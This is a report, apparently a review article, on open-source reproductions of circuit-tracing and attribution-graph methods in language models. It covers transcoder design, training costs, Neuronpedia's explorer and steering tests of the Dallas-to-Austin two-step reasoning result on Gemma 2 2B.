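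For a model outside the table, a user must supply a transcoder for every MLP. Loading them is simple. The user uploads the weights with a file that specifies where each transcoder reads and writes, then computes the top examples for each feature. Training them takes more resources. Researchers usually record the model's activations first and shuffle them, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that storing a billion tokens' worth from all layers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama would take more than 130 terabytes. They suggest using a small buffer that refills during training instead. They also found that skipping the shuffle entirely made little difference to the final result.

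### A session in the explorer

To see how Gemma 2 2B completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a user clicks "New Graph", chooses the model and types the prompt. The graph appears a few seconds later. Prompts have to be short. In August 2025, the limit for Qwen3 4B was 64 tokens.

The screen has four panels. The largest shows the whole graph, and the user can adjust the pruning threshold there. Clicking a node fills a second panel with the nodes that affect it most and the nodes it affects most. The third shows the passages on which the selected feature is most active and the tokens it promotes and suppresses most strongly. The fourth starts empty, and the user can build a simplified version of the graph there, called the subgraph.

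Users spend most of their time reading features. When the user points at a node, the explorer shows a short label written by a language model, and these labels vary in quality. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) gives the example of feature 5943 at layer 21 of the GemmaScope transcoders. An older labelling method described it as a mix of locations, political words and code. Neuronpedia's newer method, which also shows the labelling model which tokens the feature promotes, produced the label "cities". Hanna and colleagues labelled the same feature by hand as "capital cities / say a capital city" in a Dallas graph they share. The user can decide which description fits by looking at the examples in the third panel.

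The user then pins the nodes that seem to matter by clicking them with the control key held down. Pinned nodes move into the subgraph along with the edges between them. To merge several into a supernode, the user holds the G key, clicks them one after another and types a label. In their Dallas graph, Hanna and colleagues pinned 26 nodes: the output "Austin", three words of the prompt and 22 features. They put 19 of the features into five supernodes:

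| Supernode label | Features | Token they are active on |
|---|---|---|
| capital | 5 | "capital" |
| state | 2 | "state" |
| Texas | 6 | "Dallas" |
| preposition followed by place name | 2 | "is" |
| capital cities / say a capital city | 4 | "is" |

The six "Texas" features come from layers between 4 and 20. Hanna and colleagues set the pruning threshold to 0.6, below the library's default, which makes the graph smaller.

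The graph's web address contains the user's choices, including the threshold, the pinned nodes, the groups and their labels. Copying the address therefore shares the analysis, and a reader who disagrees with it can open the link, regroup the features and send back a different version. The explorer also hosts the graphs that Anthropic published for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Finally, the user tests the subgraph by clicking "Steer" and changing the activation of a node or supernode. Lin did this with the Dallas prompt in August 2025. The model answered "Texas" when he suppressed the "capital" supernode, and "Albany", the capital of New York, when he suppressed "Texas". He also added a California feature from outside the graph, at a token position and strength he chose, and the model answered "Sacramento". Lin says the results don't prove the hypothesis but are "pretty strong evidence". "Albany" is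 the most informative answer because the model lost the right state but still named a state capital, as it should if it finds the state and the capital in separate steps. As in any steering test, the result may depend on the strength the user chose.

Visitors had generated almost 5,000 graphs by 13 June 2025, about two weeks after the release, and Lindsey and colleagues reported a total of over 7,000 in August. The rate fell from roughly 330 graphs a day in the first two weeks to roughly 40 a day in the next eight. Neuronpedia's updates on the explorer in November 2025, January 2026 and April 2026 gave no newer total. The counts exclude graphs people generated on their own machines, where most of the research probably happens.

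### Other implementations

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group known for its open language models, wrote its own tracing library for CLTs, *attribute*, at about the same time as Hanna and Piotrowski wrote theirs. It also published *clt-training*, a library for training CLTs with few GPUs, which computes the model's activations during training instead of storing them.

Goodfire trained its own CLTs on GPT-2 Small and wrote its own tracing code, which it used internally. Outsiders can view the results without the code because Neuronpedia accepts graphs from any program that follows its file format. In June 2025, Neuronpedia's examples included a GPT-2 graph from Goodfire and one from EleutherAI for GELU-4L, a small research model.

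OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, extended the original method by replacing attention as well as the MLPs with sparse, readable components. Since April 2026, the explorer has offered graphs built this way for Qwen3 1.7B. Eight months earlier, Lindsey and colleagues had written that nobody had yet reproduced Anthropic's own extension to attention on an open model.

Two more projects appeared in 2026. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Harrasse et al., 2026) presents a library that trains CLTs and computes attribution graphs. Its ten authors list affiliations including the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the University of Toronto, but not Anthropic. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) presents a pipeline that traces circuits through a model's own MLP neurons, so it needs no transcoders.

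### How independent are these efforts of Anthropic?

| Effort | Who wrote the tracing code | Who trained the transcoders | Links to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| *circuit-tracer* on Gemma 2 2B with PLTs | Anthropic Fellows | Google DeepMind | Fellowship; two lead authors of the March papers are co-authors |
| *circuit-tracer* on Qwen3, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B with CLTs | Anthropic Fellows | Hanna and colleagues | The same |
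| Meta's work on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Anthropic Fellows, with Meta's changes | Meta researchers | Uses the Fellows' code |
| *attribute* | EleutherAI | EleutherAI has its own training library | Joint report with Anthropic |
| Goodfire's GPT-2 study | Goodfire | Goodfire | Joint report with Anthropic |
| OpenMOSS on Qwen3 1.7B | OpenMOSS | OpenMOSS | Extends Anthropic's published method |

The GemmaScope transcoders are the most useful release for a sceptic. Google DeepMind published them in 2024, before anyone had described attribution graphs, so nobody could have tuned them to produce a Texas feature in the right place. But the people who first used them for circuit tracing were close to the original study. The library paper lists Hanna at the University of Amsterdam and the other three authors at Anthropic.

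EleutherAI and Goodfire wrote their own code, but Lin reports that Anthropic spent significant time helping other groups understand its work and implement it properly. This help makes it less likely that a failure comes from misreading the method, but it also makes agreement between the programs weaker evidence than if each group had worked from the paper alone. Neuronpedia, which hosts graphs from all of them, lists Anthropic among its supporters, along with Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund and others.

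These ties matter little for the calculation itself, because the code is public and anyone can recompute a graph's edges and compare them. They matter more for the steps that depend on judgement, such as choosing which prompts to trace, which features to group, how hard to steer and which graphs to publish. In those steps the early open work has the same weakness as the original, since the people who chose the examples had a stake in the method.

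### The joint report of August 2025

The groups published their shared assessment, a report by Lindsey and colleagues, on Neuronpedia on 6 August 2025. Its 18 authors are from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, with Lindsey and Ameisen listed first. Much of the report is new technical work. Four teams divided up the training and testing of eleven types of transcoder, which would have taken any one team much longer.

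Hanna, Ameisen and Owen Lewis, who wrote the part on replication, say the re-implementations have "reproduced many of the findings of the original attribution graph paper". They describe the graphs as generally sensible, though some parts are uninterpretable and some pieces are missing. They also concede that the behaviours and mechanisms in small models are often less "exciting" than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and that in many cases error nodes take up so much of a graph that they hide the important circuits.

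The verdict is favourable but imprecise, because it comes with examples rather than a full account of which original case studies held up. Some examples repeat prompts from the Haiku study on Gemma 2 2B, such as the Dallas question and a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit". Others test the method on mechanisms that researchers had already found by different means. Hanna and Aaron Mueller had earlier identified features in Llama 3.2 1B that track where a clause ends, and Goodfire chose a GPT-2 mechanism for comparing numbers that Hanna and two co-authors had described in 2023.

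A third group of examples concerns spelling features, which matter for acronyms and rhymes. When the model needed a rhyme for "bent", some features promoted words ending in "-nt", "-en" or "-es", alongside features for "-ent" itself. The analysis did not establish whether the model really combines several rough rules or the transcoder split one rule into pieces.

None of the report's examples concerns medical diagnosis, refusals, jailbreaks, unfaithful reasoning or hidden goals. Three months later, Hanna and colleagues wrote that no one had yet used circuits to systematically study refusals, jailbreaks or unfaithful reasoning.

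## How well do the open transcoders stand in for the models?

The accuracy of an attribution graph of an open-weight model depends on the transcoders used to build it. If the transcoders have no feature for a step, such as Texas in the Dallas example, that step ends up in an error node, and the analyst can't steer it because interventions work by setting the values of features. Every open replication therefore tests a model and a set of transcoders together, and a failure may come from either.

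### The gap to Anthropic's transcoders

Anthropic's CLTs are much larger than the open ones. The larger of the two open CLTs for Gemma 2 2B has a twelfth as many features as the largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the one for Llama 3.2 1B has about 524,000. A more capable model probably represents more concepts and needs a larger dictionary, which explains some of this gap. Anthropic has not published Haiku's size, so outsiders can't work out how many features a 2-billion-parameter model would need for equal quality.

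Fidelity is harder to compare because few of the open sets have published figures. The table lists Anthropic's largest CLTs for Haiku and for 18L, its 18-layer research model, alongside two that Draye and colleagues trained with CLT-Forge, the library they published in March 2026.

| CLT | Features in all | Active features per token | MLP output left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18L, Anthropic | 10 million | 88 | about 11.5% |
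| Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |
| GPT-2, CLT-Forge | 295,000 | 10 (perhaps per layer) | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, CLT-Forge | 1.05 million | 22.5 (perhaps per layer) | 25.4% |

The last column combines two measures that are similar but may not be identical. Ameisen and colleagues give a normalised reconstruction error, while Draye and colleagues give the share of variance explained, so for the latter the table shows 100% minus their figure. The column before it is even less certain, because Draye and colleagues report a "mean" L0 without making clear whether they averaged over layers. If they did, their Llama CLT has about 360 active features per token across its 16 layers, which is more than Haiku's CLT has.

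Even with these doubts, the figures show that error nodes are not unique to the open tools, since the Haiku CLT also leaves more than a fifth of the MLP output unexplained. But the average error does not show which concepts are missing. Missing a rare place name adds almost nothing to the average, yet that name may be a necessary step in a particular graph, and a dictionary of 30 million features has more room for rare names than one of one million.

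Ameisen and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes and types on 18L. Adding features raised the graph scores a lot at first, then less and less. Switching from PLTs to CLTs gave the biggest single improvement. If the same holds for other models, one that has only PLTs, such as Qwen3, may be at more of a disadvantage than Gemma 2 2B with its smaller CLT.

The transcoder sets that outsiders use are the least documented. The main text of the library paper by Hanna and colleagues gives neither a reconstruction error nor a replacement score for the transcoders released with it. Users have to judge the transcoders one graph at a time, from the two scores that the explorer shows below each graph.

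Another mismatch arises when transcoders trained on a base model, which only continues text, are used on its chat version. The library's package page includes a worked example that does this with Gemma 2 2B. Anthropic, by contrast, trained the Haiku CLT on a mixture of ordinary text and the kind of data used to fine-tune the model. Transcoders trained on the base model may be good enough for a question about Texas, but there is more reason to worry that they lack the features relevant to refusals, which models largely learn during fine-tuning.

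### The joint experiments of August 2025

Most of the evidence on which design works best comes from the joint report. Lindsey and colleagues trained each variant on GPT-2 Small for 100 million tokens and measured the replacement scores of unpruned graphs on 260 prompts they had selected. They gave each variant roughly the same number of parameters. Each CLT feature needs a separate decoder for every layer it writes to, so a CLT had only 32,768 features per layer, while a PLT had 131,072. GPT-2 produces unusually large vectors at the first position, which distorted the scores, so they put an extra token at the start of every prompt and left it out of the attribution. They then compared the main designs on Llama 3.2 1B.

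At the same sparsity, CLTs had higher replacement scores than PLTs on both models, though Lindsey and colleagues add that the PLTs were "not dramatically worse". Ameisen and colleagues found that for the same training cost, CLTs did better than PLTs on some measures and about as well on others. On one analogy prompt, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long with their CLT and 3.7 with their PLTs. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) traced one acronym prompt on Gemma 3 1B and needed fewer CLT features than PLT features to cover any given share of the influence. Callum McDougall is an author of all three papers, so their results are not fully independent.

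The size of the CLTs' lead also depends on the measure, because the replacement score penalises the longer paths of PLT graphs. The perturbation test of Ameisen and colleagues checks more directly whether a graph describes the model. In that test, the directions of the predicted and actual changes matched about equally well for PLTs and CLTs. PLTs had the smaller error one layer after the perturbation, but their error grew slightly faster over several layers. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, so a bigger CLT with a better replacement score is not necessarily more faithful to the model.

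For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it makes sense to start with the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and use the per-layer transcoders (PLTs) as a check. Qwen3 has only PLTs, so its graphs are likely to have longer chains of similar features and more influence from error nodes than CLT graphs would, but that is no reason to dismiss them.

**Skip connections.** A skip transcoder has an extra matrix that carries the MLP's input straight to its predicted output:

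$$\hat{y} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec} + W_{skip}\,x$$

The skip matrix handles the linear part of the MLP's behaviour, so the features only have to model the rest. It might also have provided the benefits of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with less compute. If a feature at layer 5 adds something to the residual stream, the skip matrix at layer 6 outputs a transformed version of it, as if the feature had its own decoder at that layer.

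Skip connections lowered the reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but on GPT-2 this mostly did not raise the replacement score. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the skip matrix passes on the errors of earlier layers along with the useful signal. Everything the matrix contributes counts toward lowering reconstruction error, but only the part that comes from earlier features counts toward the replacement score, and the rest counts against it. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip PLTs did somewhat better than ordinary PLTs overall, but worse than CLTs.

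McDougall and colleagues found that skip connections also helped on their Gemma 3 1B prompt, for both PLTs and CLTs. They measured how compact the graph is, by counting the features needed to cover a given share of the influence on a single prompt, so their finding doesn't directly contradict the GPT-2 result. Their release includes transcoders with and without skip connections, so a user can trace a prompt with both and see whether the conclusion changes.

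Among transcoders of the same design, reconstruction error tracks the replacement score closely, so it is a reasonable way to choose between two CLTs of the same type. It can be misleading across designs, because a skip transcoder usually has a lower replacement score than an ordinary one with the same reconstruction error.

**Incremental CLTs.** Since most of a CLT's parameters are in its decoders, the teams also tried sharing decoders between features. In an incremental CLT, features with the same index in different layers share one decoder for each layer they write to, so the number of decoders grows linearly with the number of layers, as it does for PLTs. These models scored about as well as PLTs with the same number of parameters. Adding a skip connection brought them level with CLTs, a result that Lindsey and colleagues were still investigating when they published. A second scheme gave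 each feature one decoder for all layers, with adjustable scales and offsets, and did no better. These results make the incremental version with a skip connection worth trying for CLT-like graphs of larger models, but it is still experimental.

**Activation functions.** JumpReLU gave the best CLTs on GPT-2, slightly better than ReLU, and the main options scored similarly on Llama 3.2 1B. Anyone downloading a finished set can ignore the choice, but for training a new one, ease of tuning matters more than the small difference in score. With top-k, the user sets the number of active features directly. With ReLU or JumpReLU, sparsity depends on several interacting settings, and bad settings produce many dead features, which never activate on any text. Top-k can produce them too. Anthropic added a penalty to prevent dead features, but Lindsey and colleagues warn that it can keep features active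 that contribute nothing useful, so a low count of dead features is weak evidence of quality.

**Fine-tuning on the output.** Transcoders are trained to imitate MLP outputs, but users care about the words the model produces. The teams therefore put a set of skip PLTs into GPT-2 all at once, without error terms, and trained them further to match the original model's next-token probabilities. The KL divergence between the two models' probabilities, which is zero when they are identical, fell from 0.33 to 0.20. The unexplained share of the MLP outputs barely changed (0.226 to 0.23), and the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

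This is a small drop in one experiment, and Lindsey and colleagues think a different balance between the two training goals might have avoided it. Still, it shows that a replacement model can predict text better while its graphs depend slightly more on error nodes, so how well the replaced model predicts text is a poor basis for choosing transcoders for tracing. Draye and colleagues tried training directly on the replacement score and found the results unstable and noisy.

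The joint report recommends training transcoders five to ten times denser than the finished graph, then pruning. This advice is based on a test in which the teams took ReLU CLTs of different sparsity and pruned their graphs by different amounts. For any final graph size, very sparse transcoders with no pruning did badly, and so did dense transcoders with very heavy pruning. If an analyst can read about 100 feature nodes on a ten-token prompt, or ten per token, the transcoders should have an L0 of 50 to 100 active features per token. Anthropic's settings fit this advice, since Ameisen and colleagues aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds and pruned about nine tenths of the nodes. A user who chooses the sparsest set available to get a clean graph has probably given up influence that pruning would have kept.

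### Why CLTs are expensive

A CLT needs a decoder from each layer to itself and to every later layer, which comes to *L*(*L* + 1)/2 decoders for a model with *L* layers, while a set of PLTs needs only *L*.

| Model | Layers | Decoders for PLTs | Decoders for a CLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 16 | 136 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 26 | 351 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 62 | 1,953 |

Each decoder is large. With 48 features for each of the 2,048 numbers in Llama 3.2 1B's vectors, Draye and colleagues put the CLT at 27.4 billion parameters, while the model has about one billion. Training takes several times more memory than storing the parameters, because the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) keeps extra running statistics for each one. Lindsey and colleagues could store the parameters in 16-bit numbers but had to keep these statistics in 32-bit, or training became unstable,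 so the optimiser took up most of the memory. A PLT user can train one layer at a time on a single GPU, but a CLT user has to train all the layers together.

The other large requirement for training a CLT is storage for the MLP inputs and outputs it learns from. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers, each with two vectors of 2,048 numbers. At two bytes per number, this is about 131 kilobytes per token, or roughly the 130 terabytes that Lindsey and colleagues quote for a billion tokens.

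Researchers disagree about whether they can avoid this storage. Computing the activations during training needs none, but consecutive batches then come from the same documents. Ameisen and colleagues found that training without shuffling the tokens gave significantly worse transcoders. Lindsey and colleagues saw little effect beyond less stable training, and suggest that large batches reduce the need for shuffling. That might explain the disagreement, but nobody has published a comparison under both groups' conditions. A small team can reasonably start without shuffling if it compares the result with a shuffled run on a small model.

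Sparsity reduces computation the most. If 100 of a million features are active on a token, the decoder only has to process those 100. Ameisen and colleagues did not use this shortcut, but estimate that it could cut the computation for CLTs by a factor of up to half the number of layers. Speed also depends on the software. EleutherAI timed five decoding routines on the same data, and the slowest took 8.35 seconds while the fastest took 0.84.

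### What CLT-Forge changes

CLT-Forge tries to reduce each of these resource requirements. It stores the activations on disk with one byte per number and then compresses them. For a run on Llama 3.2 1B with 300 million tokens, this reduced the storage from about 20 terabytes to about 4. However, rounding to one byte introduces a 12.5% error in the activations, which is not small compared with the 25% that the finished CLT leaves unexplained. Storing activations is only worthwhile if the user reads them several times, for example to train several CLTs with different settings. For a single quick experiment, the library can compute them during training.

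To fit the CLT into memory, the library splits the CLT's features among the GPUs and adds up the contributions each GPU computes from its share. The more common approach, data parallelism, gives every GPU a full copy of the CLT and a different batch of text, and it runs out of memory much sooner. The library also switches to a sparse decoder partway through training, once few enough features are active. In the reported tests, the sparse decoder became faster below about 100 active features per token for a dictionary 32 times as wide as the model's vectors, and below about 20 for one 8 times as wide. The Llama run fell below the threshold about a third of the way through training.

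The Llama CLT, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, took 17 hours and 35 minutes to train on eight H100 GPUs. A smaller one for GPT-2 took about five hours on the same hardware. For both models, Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95, and conclude that the library reproduces the behaviour of closed implementations. They round these overall scores and don't break them down by prompt. Their one worked example, a GPT-2 graph for a sentence about the opposite of "large", has a replacement score of 0.77. Since scores depend on the prompts and the number of active features, these results support the claim that the code works but don't show that the CLTs are as good as Anthropic's.

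CLT-Forge's developers describe it as, to their knowledge, the first open-source implementation that can train CLTs on a model with a billion parameters. That is debatable, because EleutherAI's *clt-training* was already public in August 2025, and the joint report describes a design meant for models of one to two billion parameters. CLT-Forge's clearer advantage is that it combines training, automatic labelling, tracing and a viewer in one package, using *circuit-tracer* for the tracing.

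The Llama run took about 140 H100-hours. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic estimated 210 for a CLT on Gemma 2 2B with about twice as many features and more than three times as many training tokens. The compute needed grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, and on that basis the Llama run involved roughly a twelfth of the work and should have taken fewer than 20 hours. Ameisen and colleagues assumed that the GPUs run at half their theoretical speed, and an academic group should probably allow for several times as many hours as their method predicts.

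### How far the open sets reach

Open transcoders now cover models much larger than Gemma 2 2B, but nearly all of the larger sets, including those for Qwen3, are PLTs. The exception is the CLT for GPT-OSS 20B, listed on the library's package page as "clt-131k". The name suggests 131,000 features, but it is unclear from the name whether that is the total or the number per layer.

The most extensive set is Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind, 2025), announced on 19 December 2025. Its PLTs cover Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters and have about 16,000 or 256,000 features per layer, with 10 or 100 active per token. At the larger size, the PLTs for the 27B model's 62 layers have about 16 million features in total, so by feature count alone the gap to Anthropic has almost closed. But a PLT feature writes to only one layer, and many PLT features repeat a concept that a CLT would represent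 once.

McDougall and colleagues trained CLTs only for the 270M and 1B models. Even at that size they took a shortcut, first training single-layer transcoders and then using their features as the starting point for the CLT. Joining all these features produced many duplicates, because neighbouring layers had learnt similar ones. So they went through the layers in order, and each time they picked a feature they excluded the features in later layers that resembled it most. They also began with more active features than they wanted in the end and reduced the number over the first 50,000 training steps.

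Every Gemma Scope 2 set has a second version for the chat model, whereas the Gemma 2 chat example used base-model transcoders. McDougall and colleagues made the chat version by further training the base version on conversations in which Gemma 3 wrote the replies. Gemma 3 is therefore a better starting point than Gemma 2 for tracing refusals or jailbreaks.

The transcoders' fidelity is less well documented than their coverage. McDougall and colleagues measure how much of the original activity a dictionary fails to reproduce and how much worse the model predicts text with the dictionary inserted, using 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens. They present the results as curves and caution that researchers have no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality. For single-layer dictionaries, these tests replace one part of the model at a time, whereas a graph of the 27B model passes through 62 layers of transcoders,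 with errors at each layer feeding into the next. Their evaluation section includes attribution graphs only for the acronym prompt on Gemma 3 1B.

The number of active features also limits what a user can do with the 27B model. PLTs at 62 layers with 10 active features each give 620 feature nodes per token, so a prompt of about a dozen tokens reaches the library's default limit of 7,500. The denser version has 100 active features per layer and exceeds the limit at the second token. The memory needed to hold the graph therefore makes it hard to follow the advice to train dense and prune later for PLTs on a large model.

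Published circuits are mostly for the small models. Hanna and colleagues use only Gemma 2 2B for the two case studies in the library paper, and the graph notebooks on the package page cover Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Among the larger sets, Qwen3 has the clearest record of use, since *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traces circuits in models from that family. For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues published the 1B graphs already mentioned and listed the algorithm for addition in the 4B model as an open problem. The demonstration page for the Gemma 3 release, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), focuses on safety-relevant features in the 27B chat model. The package page lists the GPT-OSS CLT without a worked example, so newcomers have no graph there to compare with their own.

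## Did the two-step reasoning and language results reproduce?

Both results reproduced on Gemma 2 2B, but the library's developers tested each on a single prompt and pushed the features far beyond their normal values. Two further studies used more data. One repeated the state-and-capital test on 2,450 pairs of US states and got the intended answer for about a quarter of the pairs under the strictest version of the test and almost three quarters under the loosest. The other trained small multilingual models from scratch and found the same broad split between shared and language-specific features that Anthropic described in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

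### The original findings

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the Haiku study, Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that the model both identifies the state as Texas before recalling its capital and uses a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". Other paths reach "Austin" without passing through Texas.

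They then inhibited one group of features at a time in the model itself. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features made Haiku give answers that were not capitals. They also traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of California features. When they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California features on the Dallas prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento". They had fixed the groups and labels before measuring any of these effects, so they could not have adjusted them to fit the results.

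The language result came from three prompts asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Lindsey and colleagues describe three parts to the computation: the operation (find an antonym), the word it applies to (small) and the output language. They changed each part separately. Replacing the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt produced a synonym in the prompt's language each time, and replacing the features for smallness with features for heat produced the opposite of "hot". Replacing a group of language-detection features in the first few layers changed the language of the answer.

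The overlap between languages was large but incomplete. Of the 27 features in the groups labeled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The shared "say large" features often directly promoted the English word, while outputs in the other languages depended more on language-specific features.

### The Dallas prompt on Gemma 2 2B

Hanna and colleagues traced the Dallas prompt with their 2.5-million-feature CLT, labelled the features by hand and found a group for Texas. They found a group for California on the Oakland prompt. They then multiplied the activations of the Texas features on the "Dallas" token by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original value, presumably the value on the Oakland prompt. They applied the change in layers 16 to 21, which they considered late enough for every altered feature to have an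 effect. The table shows the five most likely next tokens before and after the change.

| Rank | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Austin, 0.441 | Sacramento, 0.303 |
| 2 | not, 0.077 | San, 0.112 |
| 3 | the, 0.053 | Austin, 0.087 |
| 4 | Texas, 0.041 | not, 0.077 |
| 5 | Fort, 0.036 | the, 0.041 |

The two-step account predicts this outcome. But "San", in the second row, is the first word of San Francisco, San Diego and San Jose, none of which is the state capital, so some of the effect is probably a general push towards Californian place names. Sacramento is smaller than all three, so its clear lead suggests that the model was still selecting for a capital.

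The prompt in the paper's text differs from the one in its chart of these probabilities. The chart's prompt is "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", so the probabilities are probably for that version.

### What the shortcut paths do to the claim

In the joint report of August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues describe a graph of Gemma 2 2B for a prompt with the same wording as the chart. The model activated Texas features and then "say Austin" features, but the graph also had shortcut paths straight from Dallas to Austin. Haiku's graph had both kinds of path too, so both reproduced.

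The graphs are evidence that Gemma 2 2B uses a Texas step on the way to "Austin", but they don't show that its answer depends entirely on that step. Neither the joint report nor the library paper gives the share of the influence on "Austin" that passes through Texas, though it would be easy to calculate from the graph. When the Texas features were steered to −4 times their normal activation, "Austin" still had a probability of 0.087. This could mean that a second route that bypasses Texas was still working, or that the analysts had missed some of the Texas features.

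A shortcut in a CLT graph is weak evidence that the model memorised the link, because CLTs can collapse several steps into one, as in the Copenhagen example. If the model computes Texas at layer 10 and uses it to promote "Austin" at layer 18, a CLT could learn to predict part of the layer 18 output from a Dallas feature at layer 2, and the graph would show a direct edge from Dallas to "Austin". Tracing the prompt with PLTs as well would show whether the shortcut depends on the transcoder.

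### What strong steering proves

The California swap shows that the later layers of Gemma 2 2B can turn a strong representation of California into "Sacramento". It doesn't show that the model takes this second step on the unaltered Dallas prompt, because a model that had memorised "Dallas, therefore Austin" might respond to the swap in the same way if it knew the capital of California and the experimenter forced California into its activity. Weakening Texas without adding anything is a better test. Lin's test in the explorer, where suppressing "Texas" changed the answer to "Albany", is evidence that the model does take the second step, though from a single prompt.

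Setting a feature to 10 times its usual value may put the model in a state that ordinary text never produces. In the Haiku study, Lindsey and colleagues had to set the synonym features to 6 times their normal activation, a strength they call unnatural. The answer began to change at about 4 times normal in all three languages. They also needed stronger injections when they replaced Texas with a place that is not a US state.

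Ameisen and colleagues suspect a harmless explanation, that interventions capture only part of a mechanism. A more worrying one is that the features play a minor role and the steering is strong enough to override the model's normal computation. Two checks would help tell these apart. The first is whether the effect appears at one or two times the normal activation and grows steadily, which is better evidence that the features matter than an effect that appears only at ten times. The second is whether random features steered equally hard produce the same answer, in which case the feature labels don't explain the result. For Gemma 2 2B, Hanna and colleagues report one setting per prompt and no random control.

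### Steering between 2,450 pairs of states

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran both checks on Gemma 2 2B with the same public CLT. They traced the capital prompt for one city in each of the 50 states. Labeling 50 graphs by hand would have taken too long, so they recorded which tokens each feature was active on in four or five short extra prompts, then used fixed rules to convert the pattern into a label such as "Texas" or "Say (Austin)".

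For every ordered pair of states, they then tried to move the model's answer from one capital to the other. By default they multiplied the first state's features by −2 and the second state's by 20, and left attention free to respond. An attempt counted as a success if the new capital appeared in the model's next ten tokens, with some allowance for spelling and partial words. The success rate depended heavily on which features they steered:

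- city features alone: 8.3%;
- capital features alone, including those that promote the capital's name: 19.8%;
- state features alone: 24.1%;
- all three groups together: 31.4%;
- state and capital features together: 43.6%.

When they chose the best of the seven combinations for each pair after seeing the outcomes, the rate rose to 69.8%. Searching for a better strength on the remaining failures raised it to 72.8%. Random features given the same search succeeded on 0.7% of pairs, but another of their tables gives 4.6% at the default strength. These two figures are inconsistent, because choosing the best of several attempts can't lower a success rate, though both are far below the results for labelled features.

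The headline figure of 72.8% shows that the labelled features can usually redirect the model if the experimenter can choose the settings afterwards. The 24.1% is more relevant to the two-step claim because it comes from changing only the state, as Hanna and colleagues did. Amplifying "Say (Austin)" promotes the answer directly, so it could work even if the model never used the state.

Steering can fail even on prompts where Gemma 2 2B reasons in two steps, so 24.1% doesn't measure how often it does. The steering strength of 20 was too high for many pairs, and the automatic labels may have missed features that matter. Even without steering, the model often doesn't rank the right capital first for states such as Nevada, Vermont and Alaska, which probably explains why these states rarely worked as targets. Some failures partly fit the two-step account. When Birardi and Paulo steered from Vermont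 towards Kansas, the model wrote "Hutchinson", a city in Kansas but not its capital.

Birardi and Paulo found that removing the original answer is much easier than producing the intended one. With all three groups steered at the default strength, the original capital disappeared in 92.8% of attempts, but random features also made it disappear in 83.4%. So the disappearance of "Austin" after someone suppresses Texas is very little evidence by itself. The appearance of "Sacramento" is much stronger evidence, because random features almost never produce the intended capital.

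Their search over strengths suggests that the factor of 10 in the Gemma case study was high but still in the range where steering can work. Successful strengths clustered around 2.4 and 6.9, and about 13% of successes needed 10 or more. Raising the strength to 50, 100 or 200 on 80 near misses produced no new successes and increasingly incoherent text. The comparison is rough because the two studies applied their changes to the model in different ways.

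The choice of cities may also have helped. Birardi and Paulo compared pairs of states by which features their graphs share and whether those features play the same role in both. Dallas and Oakland ranked at about the 93rd percentile of state pairs for similarity, so this pair probably makes the mechanism look tidier than it is across all 50 states.

Texas was also the only state with a published graph that people had labelled by hand, so human labels could be tested directly. Birardi and Paulo tried to change the model's answer for each of the other 49 states to Austin. Amplifying features chosen by their automatic labels worked for 40 states, with about 97 features per attempt. Using the human labels worked for 38, with about 4 features per attempt. Amplifying the most influential features in the graph, whatever their labels, worked for at most 6 states, and randomly shuffling the human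 labels worked for none. This is good evidence that the labels in the Dallas graph are informative, although these successes too come from the best combination for each state.

Birardi and Paulo repeated the experiment on three other kinds of two-step question. The third column of the table gives the success rate when they steered only the intermediate concept, such as the state, at the default strength.

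| Question | Intermediate concept | Intermediate concept alone | Best settings for each pair | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city (2,450 pairs) | State | 24.1% | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a given character (90 pairs) | Book | 63.3% | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product (132 pairs) | Company | 9.1% | 41.7% | 7.6% |
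| First name of the painter of a picture (90 pairs) | Painter | 1.1% | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The evidence for a usable intermediate step is strong for books, moderate for states, weak for products and absent for paintings. The result for paintings does not rule out an intermediate step, because first names such as "Claude" have many uses outside art and error nodes were more common in the painting graphs than in any other group. The Dallas example therefore reproduces beyond one prompt, but some two-step questions may not have an intermediate step that responds to steering.

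Birardi and Paulo tested one small model, Gemma 2 2B, with one set of transcoders, and leave larger Gemma models and Llama 3 to future work. A test of the same size on Llama or Qwen would help show how much of the variation between question types comes from Gemma 2 2B's limited knowledge.

### The Spanish and French prompts

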